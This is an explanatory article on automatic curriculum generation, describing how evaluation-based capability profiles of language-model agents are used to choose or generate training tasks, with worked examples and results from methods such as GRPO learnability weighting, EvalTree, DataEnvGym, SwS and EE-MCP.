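# Automatic curriculum generation from capability profiles: choosing an AI agent's next training tasks from its evaluation results

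## From test scores to new training tasks

Automatic curriculum generation is a family of machine learning methods that use measurements of an AI system's current abilities to choose what it practises next. The learner is an agent, a program (now usually a large language model with access to tools) that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or clicking a button. Developers often report an agent's evaluation as a single score, such as 62% of tasks solved. The same results can yield a capability profile, which breaks the score down by skill, difficulty or individual task. The method uses this profile to set the curriculum, the changing distribution of tasks on which the agent trains.

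Automatic curriculum generation is a loop of four steps. A developer evaluates the agent on a set of tasks, several times each, and records which attempts succeed. Software sorts these records into a capability profile. It then compares each entry in the profile with a target success rate and notes the gap, which is how far the measured rate falls below the target. Last, it writes or picks tasks that exercise the weak entries, and the agent trains on them. Training changes the profile, so the loop starts again with a new evaluation.

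Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran a loop of this kind three times on mathematics problems. They gave a language model up to 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems into five levels by how many attempts it needed, from solved at once to unsolved after all 256. They used the share of problems at each level to choose the levels for the next round of training. Where unsolved problems dominated, they kept a wide range of levels, because the model would have learned little from unsolved problems alone. Once the model had mastered most of the easy levels, they shifted training towards the harder ones. They set no numerical target, but followed the same order of measuring, choosing problems, training and measuring again.

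### Attempts, evaluators and two ways to train

An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has seen so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy that reads the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model draws its tokens at random from these probabilities, two attempts at the same task can differ. One complete attempt is a rollout. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it a trial in its engineering guidance.

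An evaluator is whatever scores a rollout. It may be a program that compares the final answer with a known one, a set of software tests, a second language model, or a group of human voters. Many evaluators return only pass or fail. The success rate p is then the probability that a rollout passes, and developers estimate it by running the task repeatedly. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 1% has a 92% chance of failing eight runs in a row, in which case its profile will show a success rate of zero.

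Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce the text of worked examples. Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The agent produces its own rollouts, the evaluator scores them, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, supervised fine-tuning is more practical when good demonstrations are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get.

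To find out whether the curriculum has worked, developers need held-out tasks, which they use neither for training nor for building the profile. Without them, profile scores could rise simply because the agent has got used to the tasks used to build the profile.

### Why a group of identical results teaches almost nothing

The need for variation is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the agent produces a group of G rollouts, and the evaluator gives each a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. To calculate a rollout's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the actions in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less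 likely if it is negative.

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. The update shifts the agent towards what it did in the two passing rollouts. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and, as Cai and colleagues point out, the reward-driven part of the update vanishes. The same happens if all eight pass, because every reward equals the mean of 1. Some training recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which still applies, but the developer has paid for eight rollouts whose results don't affect the update.

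A group is therefore useful only if some of its rollouts pass and others fail. If each rollout passes with probability p, all G pass with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1−p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before training it. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 51.4% of them, so drawing problems at random from that pool would waste about half of the rollouts.

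Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group as 2G√(p(1−p)), where G is the number of rollouts and p is here the share that pass. For eight rollouts, this is 8 when four pass, 6.9 when two pass, 5.3 when one passes, and 0 when none or all pass. *Learning on the Job* (2025) also derives a peak at a success rate of one half, for very large groups.

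The quantity under the square root, p(1−p), is called learnability. It is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, with a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) connect it to improvement in two steps. For a small training step, the expected gain in reward is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the model's parameters. Assuming that certain terms belonging to different tokens are uncorrelated, they then prove that this squared length cannot exceed the variance of the reward times a factor for how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Learnability therefore limits the expected gain from one update but does not guarantee that the update will reach that limit.

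The ceiling holds for algorithms that only subtract the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and Foster and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, this cancels the dependence on learnability. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* gives a more detailed analysis, in which the division weakens the preference for tasks of middling difficulty but leaves the signal proportional to √(p(1−p)). At a success rate p of 0.9, the signal is then 60% of its peak, rather than the 36% given by p(1−p). This makes only a modest difference to task choice, because under either formula the signal is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. The frontier tasks, which it solves sometimes but not always, are still the ones worth running.

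### Three skills and one training budget

Suppose a customer-service agent's profile covers three skills. The agent looks up an order's status correctly in 90% of rollouts, changes a delivery address correctly in 50%, and has never calculated a partial refund correctly. The developer wants 80% on each skill and can run a fixed number of rollouts, in groups of eight.

One plan is to divide the budget in proportion to the gaps. Order status is already above the target, so its gap of −0.1 counts as zero. The gap is 0.3 for address changes and 0.8 for refunds, so address changes get 27% of the budget and refunds get 73%. Weighting by learnability gives a very different division. Learnability is 0.09 for order status, 0.25 for address changes and 0 for refunds, so order status gets 26% of the budget, address changes get 74% and refunds get nothing.

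| Skill | Success rate | Gap | Share of budget by gap | Learnability | Share of budget by learnability | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 0.09 | 26% | 57% |
| Address change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27% | 0.25 | 74% | 99% |
| Partial refund | 0 | 0.8 | 73% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying each share by the chance of a mixed group gives the part of the budget that the agent can learn from. Under gap weighting it is about 27%, all of it from address changes. Uniform sampling gives each skill a third of the budget and produces 52% mixed groups. Learnability weighting produces 88%. (Weighting by the square root of learnability, which matches the GRPO signal more closely, would produce about 83%.) Gap weighting seems to target the agent's weaknesses most directly, but it does worse than uniform sampling because it puts nearly three quarters of the budget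 into the skill with the largest gap, where the agent has no successes to learn from.

But learnability ignores what the developer wants. It spends a quarter of the budget on a skill that already meets the target, and it would give refunds nothing for as long as the agent's success rate on them is zero. Practice on address changes might carry over to refunds, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Cai and colleagues handled such cases by adding demonstrations to each round. They took twenty problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, obtained worked solutions from a teacher, and fine-tuned the model on them before returning to reinforcement learning. Another option is to write easier refund tasks that the agent can sometimes solve. Either way, the gap to the target is still useful for deciding which skill to train, while the success rate on individual tasks determines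 whether the training has any effect.

The arithmetic assumes that all tasks within a skill are equally hard, which is often untrue of real profiles. A rate of 50% on address changes could also mean that the agent always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. Every group of attempts would then be all successes or all failures, and training on the skill that looks best in the table would teach the agent nothing. If every problem in the mathematics pool that Koyluoglu measured had a success rate near one half, fewer than 1% would have come out all correct or all wrong, but he found 51.4%. An average over a skill can hide the differences between tasks that determine whether training works, which is a reason to keep profiles detailed, down to single tasks where the budget allows.

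### Picking tasks, writing tasks and fixed orderings

Task selection means choosing from an existing pool, and methods differ mainly in when they choose. A developer can filter the pool once, before training, and remove tasks the model always or never solves. This takes little compute, but the filter goes out of date. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of tasks with a perfect success rate keeps rising during training. Its own method generates rollouts first, drops every task on which they all passed or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the selection matched to the model's current ability, but wastes the compute spent on discarded rollouts. Other methods, including Koyluoglu's, predict which tasks will produce both passes and failures before any rollouts are generated, and correct the predictions as results come in.

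Careful selection does not help once the pool has run out of frontier tasks. As Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *SENTINEL*, selection methods "cannot create signal that the pool does not provide". Targeted generation can, by producing new training tasks aimed at weaknesses in the profile, such as an easier version of a task the agent never solves or a harder version of one it has mastered. Writing these tasks is difficult because a task for a tool-using agent needs a starting state, a set of rules, a user with a request and a check for success, all consistent with one another. Otherwise, the task has no solution, or the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour.

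Both approaches differ from a fixed easy-to-hard ordering, which the designer sets beforehand. The standard reference, *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), named the idea in machine learning and formally defined it. In one experiment, a neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey images. It first saw only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes after a preset number of passes through the data, regardless of how well it was doing. It made the fewest errors on new images when the easy shapes took up the first half of the training time.

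### Early automatic curricula

Ordering a machine's lessons dates back at least to 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and moving to short, heavy ones. Methods that adapt the order to the learner came later. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) objected to fixed sequences because tasks can be hard in several different ways or have no natural order. They treated the choice of the next task as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm divides its trials among options whose rewards it must discover. The reward was learning progress, the recent change in performance, which they measured mostly as the drop in the network's error after training on an example. On a copying exercise with 169 variants, the network learned the hardest variant about twice as fast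 with their best signal as with uniform sampling, while training on that variant alone failed completely. Several other signals did worse than uniform sampling, which they called "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They guessed that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway, so uniform sampling provides an implicit but inefficient curriculum.

The survey *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) defined the field as mechanisms that adapt the distribution of training data to the agent's capabilities. Among the quantities these mechanisms maximise, it distinguished intermediate difficulty, which includes learnability, from learning progress. The two often favour the same tasks, but they differ when an agent has to guess the result of a coin toss. The agent succeeds half the time, which gives the task maximum learnability,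 but it never improves, so its learning progress is zero. The survey also criticised the field's lack of comparative studies and standard test environments.

*Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Portelas, Romac and colleagues, 2020) came close to the modern use of a capability profile. Its learners were simulated walkers and climbers that had to cross obstacle courses of varying shape. After some initial training, each new learner took a pre-test on tasks spread evenly over the range of courses, which gave one score per task. The method found the earlier learners with the most similar scores and chose the one that had finished training with the best results. The new learner then practised on the kinds of course where that predecessor had made progress, mixed with tasks from an ordinary learning-progress method in case its own needs differed.

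## Language-model benchmarks: weaknesses found with a capability tree

Few language-model benchmarks have labels detailed enough for a useful capability profile. MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems, is divided into only seven subjects, so a developer who sees low accuracy in "geometry" has little idea which problems to write next. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces finer profiles automatically. It groups a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific capabilities, measures a model's accuracy on each group and lists the groups where accuracy is low. On MATH, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues then generated training data for the weak groups and tested whether it helped.

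### Building the tree

EvalTree first has a language model read each question with its correct solution and write a short phrase describing the skill the solution needs, leaving out details specific to the question. An embedding model then converts each phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), so that phrases with similar meanings have vectors close together.

Next, the software splits the questions into groups with K-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the split with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer the vectors lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. It then splits each group the same way, stopping when no split has a positive score. This gives a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and single questions as the leaves. A language model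 then describes each node, working upwards from the leaves, by summarising its children's descriptions.

The developer completes the profile by computing the tested model's accuracy at every node. The grouping doesn't use the model's answers, so the same tree works for every model, and the software cannot form a group just because the model happened to fail the questions in it. However, questions with similar descriptions may not be similarly hard for the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *TIDE* and built a tree that does use the results. In their method, a language model proposes several ways to split a group, and the software favours splits that make each model's scores more consistent within the new groups and increase the differences between models.

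### Which nodes count as weak

The developer sets a target success rate τ, such as 40%. For each node, a binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true success rate of τ would score as low as this model did, or lower. The node counts as weak if this probability is below 5%. Smaller nodes therefore need a lower success rate to count as weak. With τ at 40%, a node of 100 questions counts as weak if the model solves 31 or fewer, and a node of 20 if it solves three or fewer. A node of five can never count as weak, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would fail all five questions with a probability of 7.8%.

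EvalTree searches from the root downwards. It keeps a node if the node is weak and all its direct children with at least 20 questions are weak too. Otherwise it moves on to the children. Zeng and colleagues explain the rule with an "algebra" node that contains basic operations and abstract algebra. Suppose the model solves 48 of 80 questions on basic operations and 12 of 120 on abstract algebra. Its overall accuracy on algebra is 30%, significantly below 40%, but if a developer generated "algebra" questions, some would cover basic operations, which the model handles fairly well. EvalTree therefore rejects the algebra node and keeps abstract algebra. It does not search below a node it has kept, so the listed weaknesses never overlap.

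The rule's drawback is that it treats a child that is not demonstrably weak as if it were strong. If the model solves 7 of 25 questions in a child node (28%), the binomial probability is 15%, so the child doesn't count as weak. EvalTree then can't keep the parent, however low the parent's accuracy is, and the child's questions may drop out of the profile altogether. EvalTree's lists are therefore precise but can miss real weaknesses.

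### Weaknesses that appear by chance

In a more detailed profile, each entry is based on fewer questions. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 0.6 on each of six skills, and the benchmark has ten questions per skill. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. On average, the lowest of the six measured rates will be about 0.40 and the highest about 0.79, even though the model is equally good at all six skills.

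A developer who generated training data for the lowest-scoring skill would probably think the training had worked, even if it had changed nothing. The model's measured rate on ten fresh questions would average 0.6, an apparent gain of 20 points. With 100 questions per skill, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the lowest measured rate averages about 0.54.

EvalTree's binomial test accounts for each node's size, which removes much of this danger. With τ at 0.4, a node of ten questions counts as weak only if the model solves at most one, and a model with a true rate of 0.6 scores that low about 0.2% of the time. False alarms are more likely where the true rate is at or just above the threshold, because each test there can have up to a 5% chance of one. A tree built from thousands of questions also has many nodes to test. If 200 nodes had true rates exactly at the threshold, up to ten would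 count as weak by chance, on average.

Statisticians usually handle this with a correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. EvalTree makes no such correction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence level holds for a single node, not the whole list, and leave any adjustment to the choice of τ. The rule about children offers some protection, since a node with large children needs several low results at once. Nodes at the bottom of the tree, which are also the smallest, need only one low result.

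Chen and colleagues checked whether weaknesses found by EvalTree and other methods held up on new questions. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, built the trees on one half, ranked the weak nodes from worst to least bad, and compared that ranking with the nodes' ranking on the other half. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across five models, EvalTree's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1, with a median of 0.35, while their own method's never fell below 0.70. They were testing a competitor, and the many values of exactly 0.8 or 1 suggest that some rankings covered only four or five nodes, which makes the correlations noisy. Still, accuracy on EvalTree's weak nodes was below the model's overall accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. The nodes EvalTree lists are usually weak, but their order is unreliable, so a developer would be unwise to spend most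 of the budget on the one ranked worst.

### Two competing methods

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier ways of describing a model's weaknesses. For TextDiff, they showed GPT-4o 50 questions the tested model had failed and 50 it had solved, asked for 20 possible weaknesses, and kept those where the tested model's accuracy was lowest. For QualEval, a language model condensed the benchmark into a flat list of 20 capabilities. Software then assigned each question to two of them and selected the capabilities with the lowest accuracy.

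One test measured how badly the model did on held-out questions that needed the skills each method had listed, with a language model judging which questions those were. The tested model scored lowest on EvalTree's weaknesses, both on MATH and on 10,000 real requests to chatbots. TextDiff had used the same judge to choose its weaknesses, which helped it. EvalTree also had an advantage, because it can produce many different lists as τ changes and the comparison used the best result from any list of at least a given length.

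For a second test, Zeng and colleagues simulated the MATH results of a model with ten planted weaknesses, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas (which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots). The model had a 70% chance of solving a question that needed none of the weak skills. In the version with the most severe weaknesses, this fell to 14% if the question needed one weak skill and to 2.8% if it needed two. The table compares the ten weaknesses that each method found in these results. Precision measures how far the questions covered by a method's list involved a planted weakness, recall measures how much of the planted weaknesses the list covered, and F1 combines the two.

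| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

EvalTree missed more of the planted weaknesses than the other methods did, but its descriptions were much narrower. For example, it named Vieta's formulas, while TextDiff gave "properties of polynomials and their roots". Narrower descriptions are more useful for targeted generation, because broad ones also lead to questions that the model can already answer. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff spent about 20 times as much as EvalTree on language-model computation, and QualEval spent about eight times as much.

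The simulation's planted weaknesses followed verbal descriptions of skills, which suited EvalTree because it groups questions the same way. A real model's failures may follow some other pattern. A low score may also come from the evaluation rather than the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Zeng and colleagues traced one apparent weakness of GPT-4 to a flaw in the voting.

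### Does training on the weaknesses help?

The most important test for a curriculum is whether data written for the listed weaknesses improves the model more than other data. Zeng and colleagues ran this test on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, with DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B. With τ at 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses on MATH and five on DS-1000. For each new training question, the software picked one weakness at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description and five example questions from its node in the tree. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and, separately, an answer.

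In the main control, GPT-4o mini received the same generic description every time. For MATH, this was general mathematical reasoning across the main school subjects. The examples it was given came from all the questions used for the profile. Each approach produced 128 training examples, and Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way on each set, with five random seeds. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,000 held-out MATH problems and 400 from DS-1000.

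| Benchmark | Before training | After training on EvalTree's weaknesses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7% | 52.4% (standard error 0.3) | 3.7 points |
| DS-1000 | 29.2% | 36.9% (standard error 0.3) | 7.7 points |

On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times as large as with the generic description, which puts the control at about 50.2%. On both benchmarks, EvalTree's data also beat data based on the same number of weaknesses from TextDiff or QualEval. Without this comparison, variety alone might have explained the result, because nine specific descriptions probably lead to more varied questions than one generic description. EvalTree's data even did slightly better than questions taken directly from the profiling set, which resemble the test questions more closely than generated ones do.

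These are large gains for 128 examples, but the evidence for targeting itself is weaker. The advantage over the generic description on MATH is about 2.2 points, or 22 problems out of 1,000, and the standard errors cover variation between seeds but not the choice of test problems. The targeted prompts also differed from the generic ones in both description and examples, so it is unclear which of the two helped. There was also no control using nodes picked at random from the tree, which would have shown how much of the gain came from targeting weak skills rather than from naming specific ones.

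The grouping method also mattered. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the tree from the same questions, using a clustering algorithm that always splits a group in two. After training, accuracy on MATH was 52.9%, about the same as with the original tree, but accuracy on DS-1000 was only 33.4%, a loss of nearly half the original gain.

In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI independently compared EvalTree with untargeted generation, in which a teacher model wrote new training examples from randomly sampled prompts. They fine-tuned four small open models on finance and on law, aiming for 1,000 examples per method, and tested them on 13 other benchmarks whose formats differed from those of the diagnostic data. EvalTree had the higher average in five of the eight combinations of model and field. Its advantage ranged from −0.7 to 3.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. The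 reported error margins come from repeated answers by the same trained models, so they don't include variation between training runs. The result is much weaker than the original, perhaps because the test questions were less similar to those used to find the weaknesses.

Gupta and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, beat random generation in all eight combinations, by 3.1 points on average. It builds its tree from the criteria in expert-written marking schemes instead of from whole questions. A typical criterion is that the answer cites the controlling statute. The tree can therefore show what a model's answers lack, as well as which types of legal question it does badly on. To limit noise, Gupta and colleagues considered only nodes with more than 30 criteria. This may help less than it seems, since the finance data has about 17 criteria per question and one poor answer can fail several of them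 together.

### Teachers with and without feedback

EvalTree's experiment ran the loop of evaluation and training once. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) provides a test environment that repeats it. A teacher model, here GPT-4o, uses each evaluation of a smaller student model to plan the student's next batch of training data.

Khan and colleagues gave the teacher feedback in three forms. An error list shows the student's result on each question. A skill list groups these results by skills that a language model has inferred from the questions. With a skill tree, the teacher either adds narrower subskills to each skill or changes how much data each existing subskill gets. A separate program then writes the examples, so the teacher no longer specifies them individually.

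The controls removed only the feedback. For the error list and the skill list, the teacher received random training questions instead of the student's errors, so the two share one control. For the skill tree, the teacher chose between its two actions at random. The table gives the student's accuracy on GQA (questions about images), MATH and LiveCodeBench (programming). The student is a different small model for each benchmark.

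| Feedback to the teacher | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 44.2% | 15.8% | 16.5% | |
| None, control for both lists | 43.5% | 19.8% | 16.5% | 1.1 |
| Error list | 47.9% | 23.4% | 18.9% | 4.6 |
| Skill list | 48.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.2 |
| None, control for the tree | 49.5% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 2.2 |
| Skill tree | 49.8% | 18.9% | 17.8% | 3.3 |

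Every form of feedback raised the average gain, but the case for sorting feedback by skill is weaker. The plain error list did best overall, and on MATH the skill list was no better than no feedback. Khan and colleagues suggest that having to teach specified skills may limit the teacher, which could otherwise concentrate on what it teaches best. Poorly chosen skills may be another reason. When the researchers replaced the inferred skills on GQA with ones assigned by human annotators, the gain rose from 4.0 to 8.8 points. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

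On MnMs, a benchmark in which the student must plan a series of tool calls, training without any feedback on the student's weaknesses raised the share of correct plans from 37% to 62%. The share reached 72% with the error list and 76% with the skill list. Nearly two thirds of the largest gain therefore came from practice on the right kind of task. Khan and colleagues treated each combination of tools as a skill, which gave far too many skills to cover. The best selection method they tried used the profile only to exclude skills on which the student was already almost perfect, then picked at random from the rest.

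Gains also depended on the difficulty of the skill. With the skill tree on MATH, skills of medium difficulty improved most, calculus and optimisation hardly improved, and trigonometry, one of the easier skills, got worse. This resembles the pattern that learnability predicts, although the students here learned by supervised fine-tuning, which does not need mixed groups. The teacher may be part of the explanation, since good questions are harder to write for hard or rare skills. The teacher's ability clearly mattered, because the average gain from the error list fell from 4.6 points to 0.8 when GPT-4o mini was the teacher.

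### New problems from failed ones

In reinforcement learning, the model must also solve new problems often enough to produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case, again in mathematics. The method first trains a model with GRPO on an existing problem set and records its success rate on each problem in every pass. A problem counts as a weakness if its success rate never reached 50% and was falling over time. The second condition excludes hard problems on which the model was still improving.

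A language model then extracted the concepts behind each failed problem, such as properties of equilateral triangles or distance formulas in three dimensions. Software recombined concepts from the same branch of mathematics, preferring ones that often appear together or have similar meanings, and a language model turned each combination into a new problem. The branches with the highest failure rates received the most new problems. Other models rated each problem's quality and wrote several solutions to it. Liang and colleagues kept a problem only if at least half of the answers agreed.

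Finally, the model to be trained attempted each new problem several times, and the problem stayed in the set if the success rate fell in a middle range, for example 25% to 75%. The method therefore uses gaps to divide the budget between subjects, and success rates to choose individual problems. The last filter also removes many faulty problems. One generated problem defined D as the midpoint of a triangle's side but also made one half of that side three units longer than the other, which is impossible. The model never produced the supposed answer, so the filter removed the problem.

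Liang and colleagues added 40,000 new problems to the original set and continued training. The control model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The averages below cover eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Control | With new problems | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% | 58.3% | 6.4 points |
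| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 points |

The averages give a lot of weight to very small tests. Two of the eight benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and the averages count only one attempt at each problem. On AIME 2025, the largest model went from 2 correct answers to 12. Liang and colleagues also report AIME results averaged over 32 attempts, where the same model went from 24.6% to 31.8%. Using those steadier figures reduces the average gain from 7.7 points to 4.3 for the 32B model and from 10.0 to 8.3 for the 7B model.

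The improvement was uneven across the weak subjects. The 7B model later solved about 20% more of the intermediate algebra problems that it had consistently failed, but only about 5% more in geometry and precalculus. When Liang and colleagues had a 14B model write, check and answer its own problems, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and its AIME results over 32 attempts got worse. They conclude that their generators may not produce problems hard enough for the most difficult benchmarks.

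The main control doesn't show whether the new problems helped because they addressed weaknesses or simply because they were new. Liang and colleagues tested this more directly in a smaller experiment, using existing problems from a large collection called Big-Math. They compared training on the 40,000 problems most similar to those the 7B model had failed with training on 40,000 chosen at random. Training on the similar problems worked better. But the model trained on random problems soon solved many of them on every attempt, after which those problems no longer affected its training. The similar problems were harder as well as more relevant, so random problems of the same difficulty might have worked just as well.

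## Desktop agents: gaps measured against fixed targets

An agent that operates a computer can often reach the same result in several ways. To bookmark a page in Chrome, for example, it can click the star in the address bar or call a software function that saves the bookmark. A profile of such an agent can therefore cover which methods it uses as well as how often it succeeds. *EE-MCP* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both, subtracted the results from fixed targets, and generated new training tasks where the agent fell short.

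### Clicking and calling tools

At each step, He and colleagues' agent receives a screenshot, descriptions of the available tools and a record of its previous actions. It can click, scroll or type at a specified position on the screen, or call a tool by giving the tool's name and input values. Tool calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other software. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a test environment for such agents, the agent's software connects to an application and automatically retrieves each tool's name, description and input format. He and colleagues gave their agent 11 tools for Chrome, 9 for the code editor VS Code and 16 for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc.

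A tool call saves the agent from locating a button in an image and can replace a long series of clicks. But tools don't cover every step. In Chrome, the agent could open the privacy settings with a tool but then had to use the graphical interface.

On *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that combine both ways of acting, models that called tools more often were generally more accurate. Even strong models called tools rarely, and He and colleagues made low tool use one of the weaknesses their method corrects. But the correlation between tool use and accuracy is across different models. More capable models may both call tools more often and solve more tasks, so a given model wouldn't necessarily solve more tasks if it called more tools.

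### Five measurements and three gaps

Anthropic's model Claude judges each rollout, and the software combines the results into a five-part profile. The paper by He and colleagues gives gap formulas for three of the parts.

| Part of the profile | What it records | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | How far the agent relies on tools, on the screen, or on both | Target share of tool calls minus measured share |
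| Difficulty | Success rates on easy, medium and hard tasks | Target minus measured rate, for each level |
| Skill | Success rates for six skills | Target minus measured rate, for each skill |
| Format | Whether tool calls have the right form and arguments | No formula |
| Efficiency | Number of steps, completed tasks and time-outs | No formula |

The six skills are retrieving data, changing data, searching, running things, navigating and changing settings. They apply to every application, so "navigating" covers both switching tabs in Chrome and going to a file in VS Code. He et al. liken the profile to a value function, reinforcement learning's estimate of future reward, although the profile contains only averages of past results.

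The actual targets are unpublished, but hypothetical ones can show how the gaps are calculated. In its first Chrome profile, the agent used tools for 43.7% of its actions and solved 80% of the easy tasks, 73% of the medium ones and 27% of the hard ones. If the targets were 50% for tool use and 80% for each level of difficulty, the gaps would be about 6 points for tool use, 0 for easy tasks, 7 for medium tasks and 53 for hard tasks.

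These gaps are not really comparable. A success rate measures what the developer wants, so a shortfall is always a problem, but the share of tool calls only measures how the agent works, and the right share depends on the task. Setting the target at 90% instead of 50% would raise the tool-use gap from 6 points to 46 without any change in the agent. On Calc, the agent used tools for 61.5% of its actions, far more than on Chrome, but solved fewer of the tasks.

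### From underused bookmark tools to new training data

Before the loop starts, Claude Sonnet 4 demonstrates a set of seed tasks. It attempts each task several times, and the software keeps the highest-scoring attempt. On Chrome, this produced 44 demonstrations. Each one records the screenshot, Claude's reasoning, the action and its result at every step.

The clearest example of gap analysis comes from the second iteration on Chrome. The profile showed that the agent relied too heavily on clicking and rarely used the tools for bookmarking a page, reopening a closed tab or deleting browsing data. A language model then wrote easy tasks that called for these tools, to teach their basic use. If the analysis followed the order of steps in the published algorithm, it used the agent from the first iteration, which already solved every easy task but only 53% of the hard ones. A developer who looked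 only at these success rates would probably have asked for harder tasks.

Each new task needs a starting state, such as a browser with certain tabs open. A language model writes a set-up script from the task description, and the software runs it and checks that the application has reached the expected state. If it hasn't, the model uses the error message to try again. This removes a lot of manual work.

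Claude then demonstrates the new tasks, and the software adds Claude's rollouts to the training pool. The agent also makes up to three attempts at a task, and its best rollout goes into the pool if it scores above 0.5. By the third iteration, the pool had grown from 44 examples to 79. To keep errors from building up, he and his colleagues fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the whole pool each time instead of continuing from the latest version of the agent.

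Gap weighting is less wasteful here than in reinforcement learning, because a demonstration gives the agent a success to imitate even on a skill it has never managed. This only works if the agent can reproduce the demonstrated actions. He et al. point out that Claude can carry out actions that a much smaller model cannot perform reliably, and that training the smaller model on them may lead it to attempt things it can't do.

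They also tested a way to improve the agent without training it. A language model compares successful and failed rollouts and writes short rules, which the software stores by skill and adds to the agent's prompt. In one Chrome task, the agent at first failed to open the print dialog after 17 steps. Once the stored rules included the shortcut Ctrl+P, it finished in one step. The rules had to be specific to help, and He and colleagues limited their number because long lists distracted the small model.

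### Results in three applications

The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved, as judged by Claude. The last column shows results for training on demonstrations combined with stored rules. He and colleagues did not test training on demonstrations alone.

| Application | Tasks | Before | Stored rules | Demonstrations and stored rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 45 | 60.0% | 62.2% | 77.8% |
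| VS Code | 30 | 53.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| Calc | 45 | 44.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |

On Chrome, the trained agent solved 35 tasks instead of 27, and the number of hard tasks it solved rose from 4 to 8 out of 15. On VS Code, training made it worse. With rules alone it solved 19 tasks, but with rules and training it solved only 13. On Calc hardly anything changed, and the agent solved none of the 15 hard tasks with any method. (Another table in the paper gives 44.4% as the best Calc result with training, which is the same as the starting point.)

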